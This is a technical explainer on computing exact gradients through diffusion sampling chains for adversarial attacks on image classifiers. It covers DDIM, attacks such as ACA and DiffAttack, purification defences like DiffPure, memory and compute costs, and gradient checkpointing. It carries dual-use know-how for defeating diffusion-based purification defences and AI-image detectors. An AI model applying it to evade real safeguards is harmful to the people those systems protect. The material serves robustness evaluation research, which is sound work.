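# Computing gradients through multistep diffusion samplers in adversarial attacks

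## Diffusion sampling and the gradient an attack needs

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for an image that the classifier labels wrongly but that looks normal to a person. The attacker usually follows a gradient, working out how each pixel affects the classifier's loss and then changing the pixels to raise it. Some attacks have to carry that gradient through a diffusion model as well. A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and gradually removes it, calling a large neural network tens or hundreds of times. The model may be the attacker's own tool for making natural-looking adversarial images, or part of a defence that cleans each incoming image before it reaches the classifier. In both cases, the attacker needs to know how a small change at the start of a long computation alters the loss at its end. That derivative takes a lot of computing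 resources to calculate, and several of the less demanding methods in use compute something that only resembles it.

### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model begins with noising, which mixes a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, from 1 for a clean image down to almost 0 for pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ receives the noisy image together with its noise level and learns to predict $\epsilon$, with the squared error as its training loss. Early samplers then walked back through all of the noise levels, often a thousand, and added a little fresh noise after each step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also supports samplers with far fewer steps and no fresh noise.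 Their sampler, DDIM, produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. One of its steps, with $e_t$ short for the network's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;e_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad\quad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;e_t+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is an estimate of the clean image: it is the noising equation solved for $x_0$, with the network's guess in place of the true noise. The step then puts that estimate back at a slightly lower noise level, using the same guess. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, a recent attack paper, collect the terms into a shorter form that makes the derivative easier to see:

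$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For instance, a step from $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ to $\bar\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$ multiplies the current state by $a_t=1.2$ and adds $b_t\approx-0.24$ times the predicted noise.

A sequence of $N$ such steps, the sampling chain, turns the starting noise $x_N$ into the image $x_0$. No step adds randomness after $x_N$ is drawn, so the chain is a deterministic, differentiable function of $x_N$. Song and colleagues also noticed that a DDIM step resembles a step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. On this interpretation, the chain follows a smooth path from noise to image, and one can try to follow that path in reverse.

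### Latents, prompts and real photographs

Most large image generators use latent diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. An encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The denoising network works entirely on latents, and a decoder turns the last one into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, works this way, so its $x_0$ is strictly a latent and the finished image is the decoder's output. This makes little difference to the derivative, because the decoder is differentiable and runs once, however long the chain. Attack papers therefore usually leave the decoder out of their formulas and treat it as the first layer of the classifier.

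A text prompt $c$ enters the network as an additional input. To make the image follow the prompt more closely, most samplers use classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the sampler calls the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and extrapolates from the second prediction past the first:

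$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Attack papers commonly use this form, in which the weight $w$ is one larger than in Ho and Salimans. Stable Diffusion's default is $w=7.5$. A guided chain of $N$ steps makes two network calls per step, $2N$ in total, and its derivative has to pass through all of them.

An attacker who wants to alter a particular photograph also needs some $x_N$ that leads to it. DDIM inversion finds one by stepping from the image towards noise. The exact reverse of a step would require the network's prediction at the noisier state, which is the very thing the attacker is looking for, so the method substitutes the prediction at the cleaner state it already has:

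$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;x_t+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

If the steps are small, the two predictions nearly agree, but the errors still accumulate and strong guidance magnifies them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, deal with this in their attack, ACA, by inverting with $w=1$ and recording every state. They then tune the embedding of the empty prompt, step by step, until the guided chain at $w=7.5$ reproduces the recorded states. This tuning also uses gradients, but each gradient passes through only one denoising step, and the tuning finishes before the attack begins.

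### The attack as an optimization problem

Once it has $x_N$, ACA searches for a change $\delta$ to it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(F(x_0),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa,\qquad x_0=\Omega(x_N+\delta)$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $\Omega$ the whole sampling chain, and $\kappa$ the most that any single number in the starting noise may change. The loss $L$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, which grows as the correct label loses probability, minus a small penalty for drifting away from the original picture. Limiting the noise does little to directly limit how much the pixels change, so ACA relies on the diffusion model to keep the result looking like a photograph.

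Other attacks start further down the chain. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, which uses a 20-step sampler but inverts the image through only five steps. It optimizes the resulting latent, then denoises for five steps to get an image. (Kang and colleagues used the same name for an unrelated 2023 attack on purification defences.) The change to the image has no hard cap, but a term in the loss keeps the network's self-attention maps, which capture the layout of the picture, close to those of the original.

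Starting late is a compromise, because a noisier latent lets the attack change the image more but also damage it. With the other structural controls off, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images departs from real ones (lower is better), was 97.9 for ten inverted steps and 66.7 for five. Pan and colleagues add that gradients through long chains can explode, which is another reason to start late. A late start also shortens the gradient computation, because the gradient passes only through the steps after the optimized latent. In the standard setting of Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack, there are five such steps, whatever the sampler's nominal length.

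The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). (In an attack it climbs the loss, despite the name.) Each attack iteration computes one gradient, takes a small step, and pulls the result back inside the permitted region:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\kappa\Big(\delta_k+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, the projection $\Pi_\kappa$ clips every entry of $\delta$ to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and the attack repeats the update $K$ times. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) uses this rule against detectors of AI-generated images, where the gradient must be computed through a multistep DDIM inversion. ACA adds momentum, a running average of past gradients. Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack uses the gradient in AdamW, a general-purpose optimizer, for 30 iterations.

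PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an approximation that scales the whole gradient by a positive constant produces the same step. An approximation error that flips signs changes the step's direction.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target classifier's architecture and weights and can differentiate it. In a transfer attack, the target's internals are hidden, so the attacker differentiates a substitute classifier and hopes the resulting image also fools the target. Both ACA and Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack aim mainly at transfer, but they have full access to the diffusion model in either case. Images can be much less effective against other classifiers than against the one used to build them. When Chen and colleagues built images against ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 3.7%, while the other ten test classifiers averaged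 39.2%.

### A product of Jacobians

What PGD asks for is $\nabla_{x_N}L$, the effect of each number in the starting noise on the final loss. (Since $\delta$ is simply added to $x_N$, the gradient with respect to either is the same.) Write $J_t=\partial x_{t-1}/\partial x_t$ for the Jacobian of one step, the matrix of derivatives of the step's output with respect to its input. The chain rule then gives

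$$\nabla_{x_N}L \;=\; J_N^{\top}\,J_{N-1}^{\top}\cdots J_2^{\top}\,J_1^{\top}\;\nabla_{x_0}L,\qquad\quad J_t=a_t I+b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}$$

with one factor for every denoising step. The form of $J_t$ follows directly from the short version of the DDIM update. Under classifier-free guidance, $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ takes the place of $\epsilon_\theta$, and the derivative becomes the same weighted combination of two network derivatives.

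Nobody computes these matrices. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the Jacobian of one denoising step in pixel space would have about 22.7 billion entries. Latents are smaller, but computing each Jacobian would still take a separate backward pass through the network for every row, and the attacker would then have to multiply $N$ matrices together.

The loss is a single number, and this is what makes the matrices unnecessary. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the technique behind all neural-network training, starts from the vector $g_0=\nabla_{x_0}L$, which has one entry per number in $x_0$, and works from the image back towards the noise:

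$$g_t \;=\; J_t^{\top}g_{t-1}\;=\;a_t\,g_{t-1}+b_t\left(\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

Each line of this recursion is a vector-Jacobian product. To compute the last term, the software starts with $g_{t-1}$ at the network's output and works backwards, using each layer's simple rule for converting a gradient at its output into a gradient at its input. A single backward pass therefore gives the product of $g_{t-1}$ with the network's whole Jacobian without storing that matrix in memory. After $N$ rounds, $g_N$ is the exact gradient of the chain as it ran, up to rounding.

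In this recursion, multiplying by $a_t$ takes almost no computation, since the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ in advance. The other term needs a backward pass through the large network, using the state $x_t$ from the forward run and the internal activations from that call. Storing those activations for all $N$ steps exhausts a graphics card's memory. The attacker also cannot do the steps in parallel, because $g_t$ depends on $g_{t-1}$.

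Chen and colleagues judged the full computation infeasible for ACA and replaced the entire product with a constant. Pan and colleagues list ACA among the attacks that backpropagate through many denoising steps, but its published algorithm does not do this.

### Classifier guidance is a different computation

It is easy to confuse this with another way of combining a classifier's gradient and a diffusion model. Classifier guidance, the older technique that classifier-free guidance replaced, alters the predicted noise at every step:

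$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-w\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The classifier $p(c\mid x_t)$ takes the current noisy state as input, so it must be trained on noisy images, and its gradient gives the direction in which the sampler shifts that state. The sampler doesn't account for how the shift will affect the remaining steps, so the computation contains no derivative from one step to the next and no product of Jacobians. Ho and Salimans remark that such sampling can itself look like a gradient-based attack on the classifier, and some attacks use it as one. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), AdvDiff adds an adversarial term of this kind during sampling.

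A guided sampler can also give the classifier the network's current estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy state. Computing the correct gradient then requires differentiating through one network call. *MedDiME* (2026), a method for editing medical images, avoids this by taking the gradient at the estimated image and multiplying it by a scalar that depends on the noise level. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also avoids the classifier's derivative, estimating a direction at each step from a limited number of queries to the target.

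Guided sampling and an attack on $x_N$ with exact gradients therefore require different amounts of computation. The sampler needs about $N$ short gradients in one run of the chain, while the attack needs $K$ gradients, each through all $N$ steps.

### Who owns the sampling chain

The effect of an inaccurate gradient depends on who controls the sampling chain. In ACA and in Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack, the attacker controls it and can test the finished image directly on the classifier. If the classifier gets the label wrong, the attack has succeeded, however crude the gradient was. An inaccurate gradient wastes iterations, and on some images the search will miss an adversarial example that a better gradient would have found, but it cannot cause a failed attack to be counted as a success. The reported success rate is then an underestimate of what is possible in the same search space. Gradient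 accuracy is even less closely tied to success in transfer attacks, because even the exact gradient comes from the substitute classifier and is only a guess at the target's. A more accurate gradient therefore may not raise the success rate proportionately.

The attack is harder when the chain is part of a defence. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known example, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure adds enough noise to each incoming image to drown out a small adversarial perturbation, but not enough to erase what the picture shows. It then denoises the result and passes it to an ordinary classifier. The attacker now changes the pixels of the input image within a small bound, and the change has to survive this purification. The required gradient is the same product of Jacobians multiplied by the constant $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ at the defence's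 chosen noise level, because the added noise does not depend on the image.

DiffPure is also random. It draws new noise when it corrupts the image and again at each denoising step, so the same input gives a slightly different loss every time. A gradient from one run may point in a direction that helps only for that run's noise. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $M$ independent runs:

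$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(x;\xi)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(x;\xi_m)$$

Here $\xi_m$ stands for all the noise of run $m$. With that noise held fixed, each run is an ordinary deterministic chain with its own Jacobian product, so EOT multiplies the price of an attack iteration by $M$. Averaging reduces the scatter between runs. It does nothing for a gradient formula that is wrong in the same way in every run. (A deterministic DDIM chain has no such scatter to average. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack as backpropagating through a stochastic differential equation, but its sampler is plain DDIM.)

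Researchers judge a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. An attack can fail because the defence withstood it or because the attacker followed an inaccurate gradient. Robust accuracy counts both kinds of failure, so an inaccurate gradient makes the defence look stronger than it is. Nie and colleagues knew of this problem when they introduced DiffPure. They observed that the memory needed for the full gradient had been an obstacle for earlier purification defences, whose designers had tested them either with black-box attacks alone or with approximate gradients.

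## What full backpropagation costs

The memory obstacle that Nie and colleagues described arises because backpropagation goes through the network calls in reverse order. It needs the first call's activations last, so the plain method stores the activations of every call until the backward pass reaches them. Watson, Chan and colleagues (2022) had the same problem when they tuned samplers by gradient descent in *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality*, and noted that memory grows linearly with the number of denoising steps.

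### A model of memory

Let $A$ be the memory that the activations of one network call occupy, and $W$ the memory for the model weights. Let $g$ be 2 if the sampler uses classifier-free guidance and 1 if it doesn't. One gradient then needs about

$$\text{memory}\;\approx\;W+g\,N\,A+A_{\text{dec}}+A_{\text{cls}}$$

where the last two terms are the activations of the decoder and the classifier, which each run once. The weights count once because every step uses the same network. The number of attack iterations $K$ is absent, since the software frees the activations after each gradient. EOT adds nothing either, provided the attacker processes the $M$ runs one after another. Attacking several images at once multiplies every term except $W$.

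Suppose a chain has 50 steps, each network call stores 2 GB of activations, and guidance is switched on. The activations alone then take $50\times2\times2=200$ GB. An Nvidia A100, a common card in this research, has at most 80 GB. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has up to 288 GB, which is enough for this example but not for a chain of 100 steps.

The states between steps take far less memory than the activations. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 image has $4\times64\times64$ numbers, which take 64 KB as 32-bit floats, so fifty latents take about 3 MB. In the example, the activations from each guided step take about 60,000 times as much memory as its result. An attacker can therefore store only the results and recompute the activations later, a technique called gradient checkpointing.

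The example's 2 GB per call can be checked against memory estimates in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Training Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes 20 GB, and from this they estimated about 1 TB for the whole chain. That includes memory for the gradients of the weights, because they were fine-tuning the model. When they trained only small add-on matrices and left the original weights fixed, the estimate fell to about 500 GB, or 10 GB per step. This is the closer comparison for an attack, which doesn't change the weights, and the example's figure is 4 GB per guided step. The 500 GB estimate is probably somewhat high, because it multiplies everything by the number of steps, including the weights.

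Measured increases in memory are more informative than totals estimated by multiplication. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning video generators, reports that peak memory rose from 56 GB to 75 GB when the number of differentiated steps went from one to four. Each additional step therefore added a little over 6 GB to a fixed base of about 50 GB. If memory kept growing linearly, 50 steps would need about 370 GB.

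The memory needed per step varies greatly with the model, and even three steps may be too many. *Invertible Diffusion Models for Compressed Sensing* (2024) describes training a three-step chain end to end with Stable Diffusion's network as infeasible on four 80 GB A100s. *Anchored Inertial Proposals with Objective Verification for Diffusion-Prior Inverse Problems* (2026), however, reports running DMPlug, which backpropagates through three connected DDIM steps, on one workstation card in a comparison of image-restoration methods. The model processed face images one at a time with its weights fixed, and DMPlug still needed substantially more memory than the methods that don't differentiate the network.

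People who fine-tune diffusion models can save memory by differentiating only the last few sampling steps, because the weights are used in every step and so receive some gradient from each. *Diffusion-DRF* does this, and its overall score rose from 53.16 with one differentiated step to 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 with two, three and four, so each added step helped less. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), a theoretical comparison of fine-tuning methods, notes that the shortened gradient is no longer consistent with the full one, but that the full one needs a prohibitive amount of memory at scale. An attacker who optimizes the starting noise $x_N$ can't shorten the gradient this way, because the noise enters the chain only at the first sampling step. If the software stops the gradient anywhere before $x_N$, the attacker gets a gradient of exactly zero.

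### What fills the memory of one call

A layer that multiplies its input by fixed weights needs only those weights to pass a gradient backwards. Most other operations also need values from the forward pass. The slope of an activation function depends on its input, so the software must store that input. A normalization layer needs the values it normalized and their mean and spread. Attention multiplies one set of activations by another, and the derivative with respect to either set requires the other.

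Stable Diffusion's network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at its original resolution, shrinks it in stages and then enlarges it again. At the original resolution, the network uses 320 channels and the latent has four, so one internal array is 80 times the size of the latent, and there are many such arrays. The first and last blocks, which work at this resolution, account for much of the total size of the network's internal arrays.

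Attention can take even more memory. It compares every position with every other, and a 64 by 64 latent has 4,096 positions, so the table of comparisons has about 16.8 million entries. With eight attention heads at 16 bits per entry, one layer's tables take 268 MB. The U-Net has several such layers, which alone could use most of a 2 GB budget. Newer attention software avoids storing the tables by recomputing them piece by piece, which is one reason published memory figures for the same model differ so much.

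Many recent generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. The number of patches stays the same throughout, so each block adds about the same amount of activation memory. *Xema* (2026), a system for running such models efficiently, treats their activation size as roughly proportional to height times width times the number of video frames. It covers ordinary generation, where the software can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Full backpropagation has to keep the activations from every layer and every sampling step in memory at once.

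The fixed terms have grown too. *Xema* lists Flux.2, a recent image generator, at 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, its weights occupy 64 GB and leave 16 GB free on an 80 GB A100. The software that allocates GPU memory also reserves more than it uses, because new arrays don't always fit the gaps left by old ones, and the full reserved amount has to fit on the card.

The decoder runs only once, but it works at the full resolution of the image. *GLASS Flows* (2025), which steers a text-to-image model with the gradient of a reward, ran out of memory on an 80 GB A100 when differentiating through a single network call and the decoder, at 768 by 1,360 pixels and in reduced precision. It then lowered the resolution to 676 by 676, which reduced the decoder's memory use, and left the denoising network out of the derivative. An attack on a large modern generator can therefore run out of memory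 even at $N=1$.

### Counting compute

Time follows a similar formula, except that $K$ and $M$ now matter. Each attack iteration makes $N$ forward calls and then $N$ backward passes, or twice as many of both with guidance. By convention, one backward pass counts as about two forward calls. The convention comes from training, where each layer does one multiplication on the way forward and two on the way back: one for the gradient of its input, one for the gradient of its weights. An attacker has no use for the second, so the true ratio can be lower if the software skips that work. With the convention, the cost of attacking one image is

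$$\text{compute}\;\approx\;3\,g\,N\,K\,M\quad\text{network calls}$$

plus a comparatively small amount for the decoder and classifier. With 50 guided steps, a single gradient costs the equivalent of 300 network calls, while generating the image takes 100. Thirty attack iterations bring the bill to 9,000.

Suppose a purification defence uses 50 unguided steps, and an attack on it uses 20 iterations with 20 EOT runs per gradient. Attacking one image then takes 60,000 network calls, compared with the 50 the defender needs to clean it.

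The formula also shows how much computation starting late saves. Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack differentiates five steps in each of 30 iterations, so its gradients take about 450 network calls, or 900 with guidance. Differentiating all 20 steps of its sampler would take four times as many.

*DITTO* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the starting noise of a music generator, which is the same computation with a musical target in place of a classifier. The time per optimization step grew almost in proportion to $N$, from 1.86 seconds with a 20-step sampler to 4.47 seconds with 50 steps. That is a ratio of 2.4, and the formula predicts 2.5. The method recomputes activations, which raises both times but should leave the ratio nearly unchanged.

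### Exploding and vanishing products

Even the exact gradient may be a poor guide for the attacker, because it is the product of many Jacobians. If each one stretches the gradient by a factor of 1.1, fifty of them stretch it by $1.1^{50}\approx117$, and the gradient explodes. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ of its length, and the gradient vanishes. Both problems are well known in recurrent neural networks, which apply one network repeatedly to a changing state. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the sampling chain as a recurrent network.

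A longer chain is not necessarily less stable, because a sampler's steps get smaller as their number grows. If 100 half-size steps follow the same path as the 50, each stretches the gradient by about $\sqrt{1.1}\approx1.05$, and the product is still 117.

The DDIM formula itself gives some idea of the factors. Without the network's derivative, each Jacobian is just the number $a_t$. These numbers cancel in sequence when multiplied together:

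$$\prod_{t=1}^{N}a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{0}}{\bar\alpha_N}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}}$$

*ADT* (2025), a fine-tuning method, derives this growth and uses it to explain why an earlier method's gradients explode. At the end of Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, where $\bar\alpha_N\approx0.0047$, the product is about 15 regardless of the number of steps.

This is not yet the exact gradient, because the network's derivative pulls the other way ($b_t$ is negative). A simple case shows how strongly. If the images were themselves Gaussian noise of unit variance, the best possible prediction would be $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$, and the Jacobian of a step would become the number

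$$a_t+b_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}\bar\alpha_t}+\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

For the step from $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ to $0.36$, $a_t$ alone is 1.2, but the complete factor is 0.993. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the complete factor depends on the direction. The chain amplifies differences in the noise that determine which picture is produced, and shrinks those that would only make the picture look unnatural.

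Small steps do not guarantee stability either. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) uses a diffusion sampler to make discrete choices, and measures how much the gradient varies over batches of 500 samples. When the last step started very close to zero noise, where the sampler's output changes abruptly, adding steps made the gradient vary substantially more. When the last step started at a higher noise level, the number of steps made little difference. The instability in that experiment came from the abrupt changes near zero noise, and additional steps nearby amplified it.

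Most published gradient measurements for image generators are of gradients with respect to the weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, found that gradient norms explode as they differentiate through more of Stable Diffusion's 50 steps. Their results got worse beyond ten differentiated steps, and clipping large gradients only partly fixed this. Dou and colleagues plot a similar rise in gradient norms. But the weight gradient is a sum with one term per differentiated step, so its norm can grow even if no single product does. Neither study's plot shows the gradient with respect to $x_N$, which is a single product.

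Poor results with more differentiated steps can also come from over-optimizing the reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that full backpropagation caused their model to produce the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. They attributed this to over-optimization, which suggests that the gradient was too effective for their purposes.

Novack and colleagues' experiment is closer to an attack because they optimized the starting noise. The mean squared error between the generated music's loudness curve and the target was 4.8 with 20 sampling steps and 7.6 with 50. They suspect that the longer chain makes backpropagation harder, but did not report gradient norms to confirm it. Reaching a fixed error threshold took about as many optimization steps in both cases (44 and 47), so the longer chain did not slow the early part of the search much.

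*End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) uses a heuristic rather than a measurement to suggest that the most recent steps may dominate the gradient, since each DDIM step is close to the identity. That method optimizes a conditioning input, which enters the network at every step, so each step makes its own contribution to the gradient. The gradient for the starting noise has no separate contributions to compare because all of it passes through every step.

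Even an exact gradient, once it has exploded, is accurate only within a very small neighbourhood. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 entries, and changing each by 0.1 produces a change of length 12.8. If that change lies along a direction that the chain stretches 117-fold, the gradient predicts a change of length 1,500 in the finished latent, whose own length is typically around 128. The prediction must therefore fail long before the step is complete. Smaller steps help, but then the attack needs more iterations, each requiring a full backpropagation through the sampler.

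### Low precision and the direction of a step

Storing activations in 16 bits instead of 32 halves $A$, so most attackers have good reason to do it. One common format, float16, represents positive values from about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 65,504. A gradient entry of $10^{-6}$ fits, but it rounds to zero after a vanishing product multiplies it by 0.005. An exploding product can overflow to infinity instead. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass protects small entries but can make large ones overflow.

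The other common format, bfloat16, covers about the same range as 32-bit floats and largely avoids both problems, but it rounds each number by up to 0.4%. Every layer of every step adds rounding errors, and the remaining Jacobians amplify or shrink them along with the gradient.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so errors of scale don't affect its updates, even when the gradient is 117 times too long. They also don't affect updates that divide the gradient by its own length, and they barely affect AdamW, which divides by a running measure of the gradient's size. But Dou and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 in their attack experiment, so the scale of each gradient directly affected how far the noise moved.

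Rescaling a gradient can't correct its direction. Suppose a gradient has entries 3 and −0.1, and an error adds 0.2 to the second. The error is less than 7% of the vector's length, but it makes the second entry positive. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves the second input coordinate as far as the first, in the wrong direction. If an entry rounds to zero, PGD doesn't move that coordinate at all. If the chain stretches one direction by a factor of 1.1 per step and shrinks another by a factor of 0.9, the first outweighs the second by a factor of about 23,000 after 50 steps. Dividing the gradient by its total length doesn't change that ratio.

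## Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing, sometimes called rematerialization, saves only the states between denoising steps and recomputes the activations during the backward pass. It takes more computing time than plain backpropagation, but it returns the exact gradient.

### The algorithm

Software that tracks gradients builds a computation graph as it runs, which is a record of every operation together with the activations that its derivative will need. The attacker first runs the whole sampling chain with this tracking switched off, so each layer's activations disappear once later layers have used them, and saves only the state after each step. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the finished image in the ordinary way, and goes back through the chain one step at a time:

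```
x[N] = starting noise
for t = N, N-1, ..., 1:
    x[t-1] = step(x[t], t)            # no graph; save x[t-1]

g = gradient of the loss with respect to x[0]

for t = 1, 2, ..., N:
    z   = copy of x[t]
    out = step(z, t)                  # same step again, with a graph
    g   = gradient of sum(g * out) with respect to z
    discard the graph

return g                              # gradient with respect to x[N]
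```

The expression `sum(g * out)` reduces the step's output to a single number, the starting point for reverse-mode differentiation. If the software treats the old `g` as a constant, the gradient of that number is $J_t^{\top}g_{t-1}$, the vector-Jacobian product required by the chain rule. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) uses the same construction to attack purification defences, under the name "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding".

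A chain of two squarings illustrates the method. Starting from $x_2=3$, the forward run gives $x_1=9$ and $x_0=81$. If the loss is $x_0$, the backward run starts with $g=1$. It squares the saved 9 again, computes the slope 18, and sets $g=1\times18=18$. It then squares the saved 3 again, computes the slope 6, and sets $g=18\times6=108$. Differentiating $x^4$ directly at 3 also gives $4\times27=108$.

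The result is exact because $g_t=J_t^{\top}g_{t-1}$ depends only on the incoming gradient and the Jacobian at $x_t$. Rerunning the same step from the same saved state produces the same activations and therefore the same Jacobian. Because it leaves the gradient unchanged, checkpointing does not prevent exploding or vanishing gradients. Kang and colleagues address those separately, with an additional loss that pushes the denoised states away from the corresponding noised ones at several points along the chain. Checkpointing also works with such a loss. When the backward run reaches a state that has its own loss term, the attacker adds that term's gradient to $g$ and continues.

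### Constant activation memory

With $S$ for the size of one saved state and the other symbols as before, a checkpointed gradient needs about

$$\text{memory}\;\approx\;W+N\,S+\max\big(g\,A,\;A_{\text{dec}}+A_{\text{cls}}\big)$$

Here $g$ is again the guidance factor, 1 or 2. The maximum replaces a sum because the software can discard the classifier's and decoder's activations before it recomputes the first denoising step. In the earlier example of 50 guided steps, activation memory for the chain falls from 200 GB to 4 GB, and the saved latents add 3 MB.

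Activation memory stays constant as $N$ grows, but the memory for saved states grows slowly. Papers often describe the method as using constant, or $O(1)$, memory, leaving out the saved states. Novack and colleagues count both for their music generator, giving the total as the memory for one backward pass through a model call plus the stored latents and the prompt information.

In guided sampling, the gradient is a weighted sum of two network gradients, so the attacker can rebuild the two network calls one after the other and add the results. This further reduces memory use, from 4 GB to 2 GB.

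*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking gradients through five consecutive denoising steps of a 2 GB purification model takes up to 25 GB of memory for 256 by 256 pixel images. If the model accounts for 2 GB of that total, each step adds about 4.6 GB. Checkpointing every step should reduce the total to around 7 GB, whether there are five steps or fifty.

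### Where to put the checkpoints

Checkpointing is older than diffusion models, and its best-known schedule suits a different problem. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, divided a network of $n$ layers into $k$ segments, saved only each segment's output, and rebuilt one segment at a time during the backward pass. The memory then has two parts, one for the layers in the current segment and one for the saved outputs:

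$$\text{memory}\;\propto\;\frac{n}{k}+k$$

The sum is smallest at $k=\sqrt n$, where it equals $2\sqrt n$. A 100-layer network split into ten segments therefore needs memory for about 20 layers instead of 100.

This square-root rule assumes that a saved output takes about as much memory as the activations discarded for one layer. In a sampling chain, a saved latent takes far less memory than one step's activations, so segments longer than one step use more memory overall. Dividing the 50 guided steps into segments of seven would store 42 fewer latents, saving less than 3 MB, but would hold seven steps' activations at once, which take 28 GB. The longer segments wouldn't save time either, because both schedules recompute every step once.

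Finer checkpoints help when the activations of a single network call don't fit in memory. The software can then save the arrays passed between the network's blocks and recompute the activations inside one block at a time. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023) uses this method in ACE, a tool that perturbs artworks so that diffusion models fine-tuned on them produce spoiled images. Each ACE gradient passes through only one network call, so there is no chain of sampling steps to divide. With checkpoints in the downsampling, middle and upsampling blocks of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, ACE needed 5.77 GB of memory, compared with 6.16 to 7.33 GB for three earlier tools. ACE also uses memory-efficient attention and 16-bit numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkpointing.

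Choosing good checkpoints inside a U-Net is harder than choosing them along the chain, because the network passes some arrays directly from its early blocks to its late ones. *Optimal Gradient Checkpoint Search for Arbitrary Computation Graphs* addresses the general problem of choosing checkpoints in networks with such connections. It calculates total memory as the saved arrays plus the largest piece that the software has to rebuild at once.

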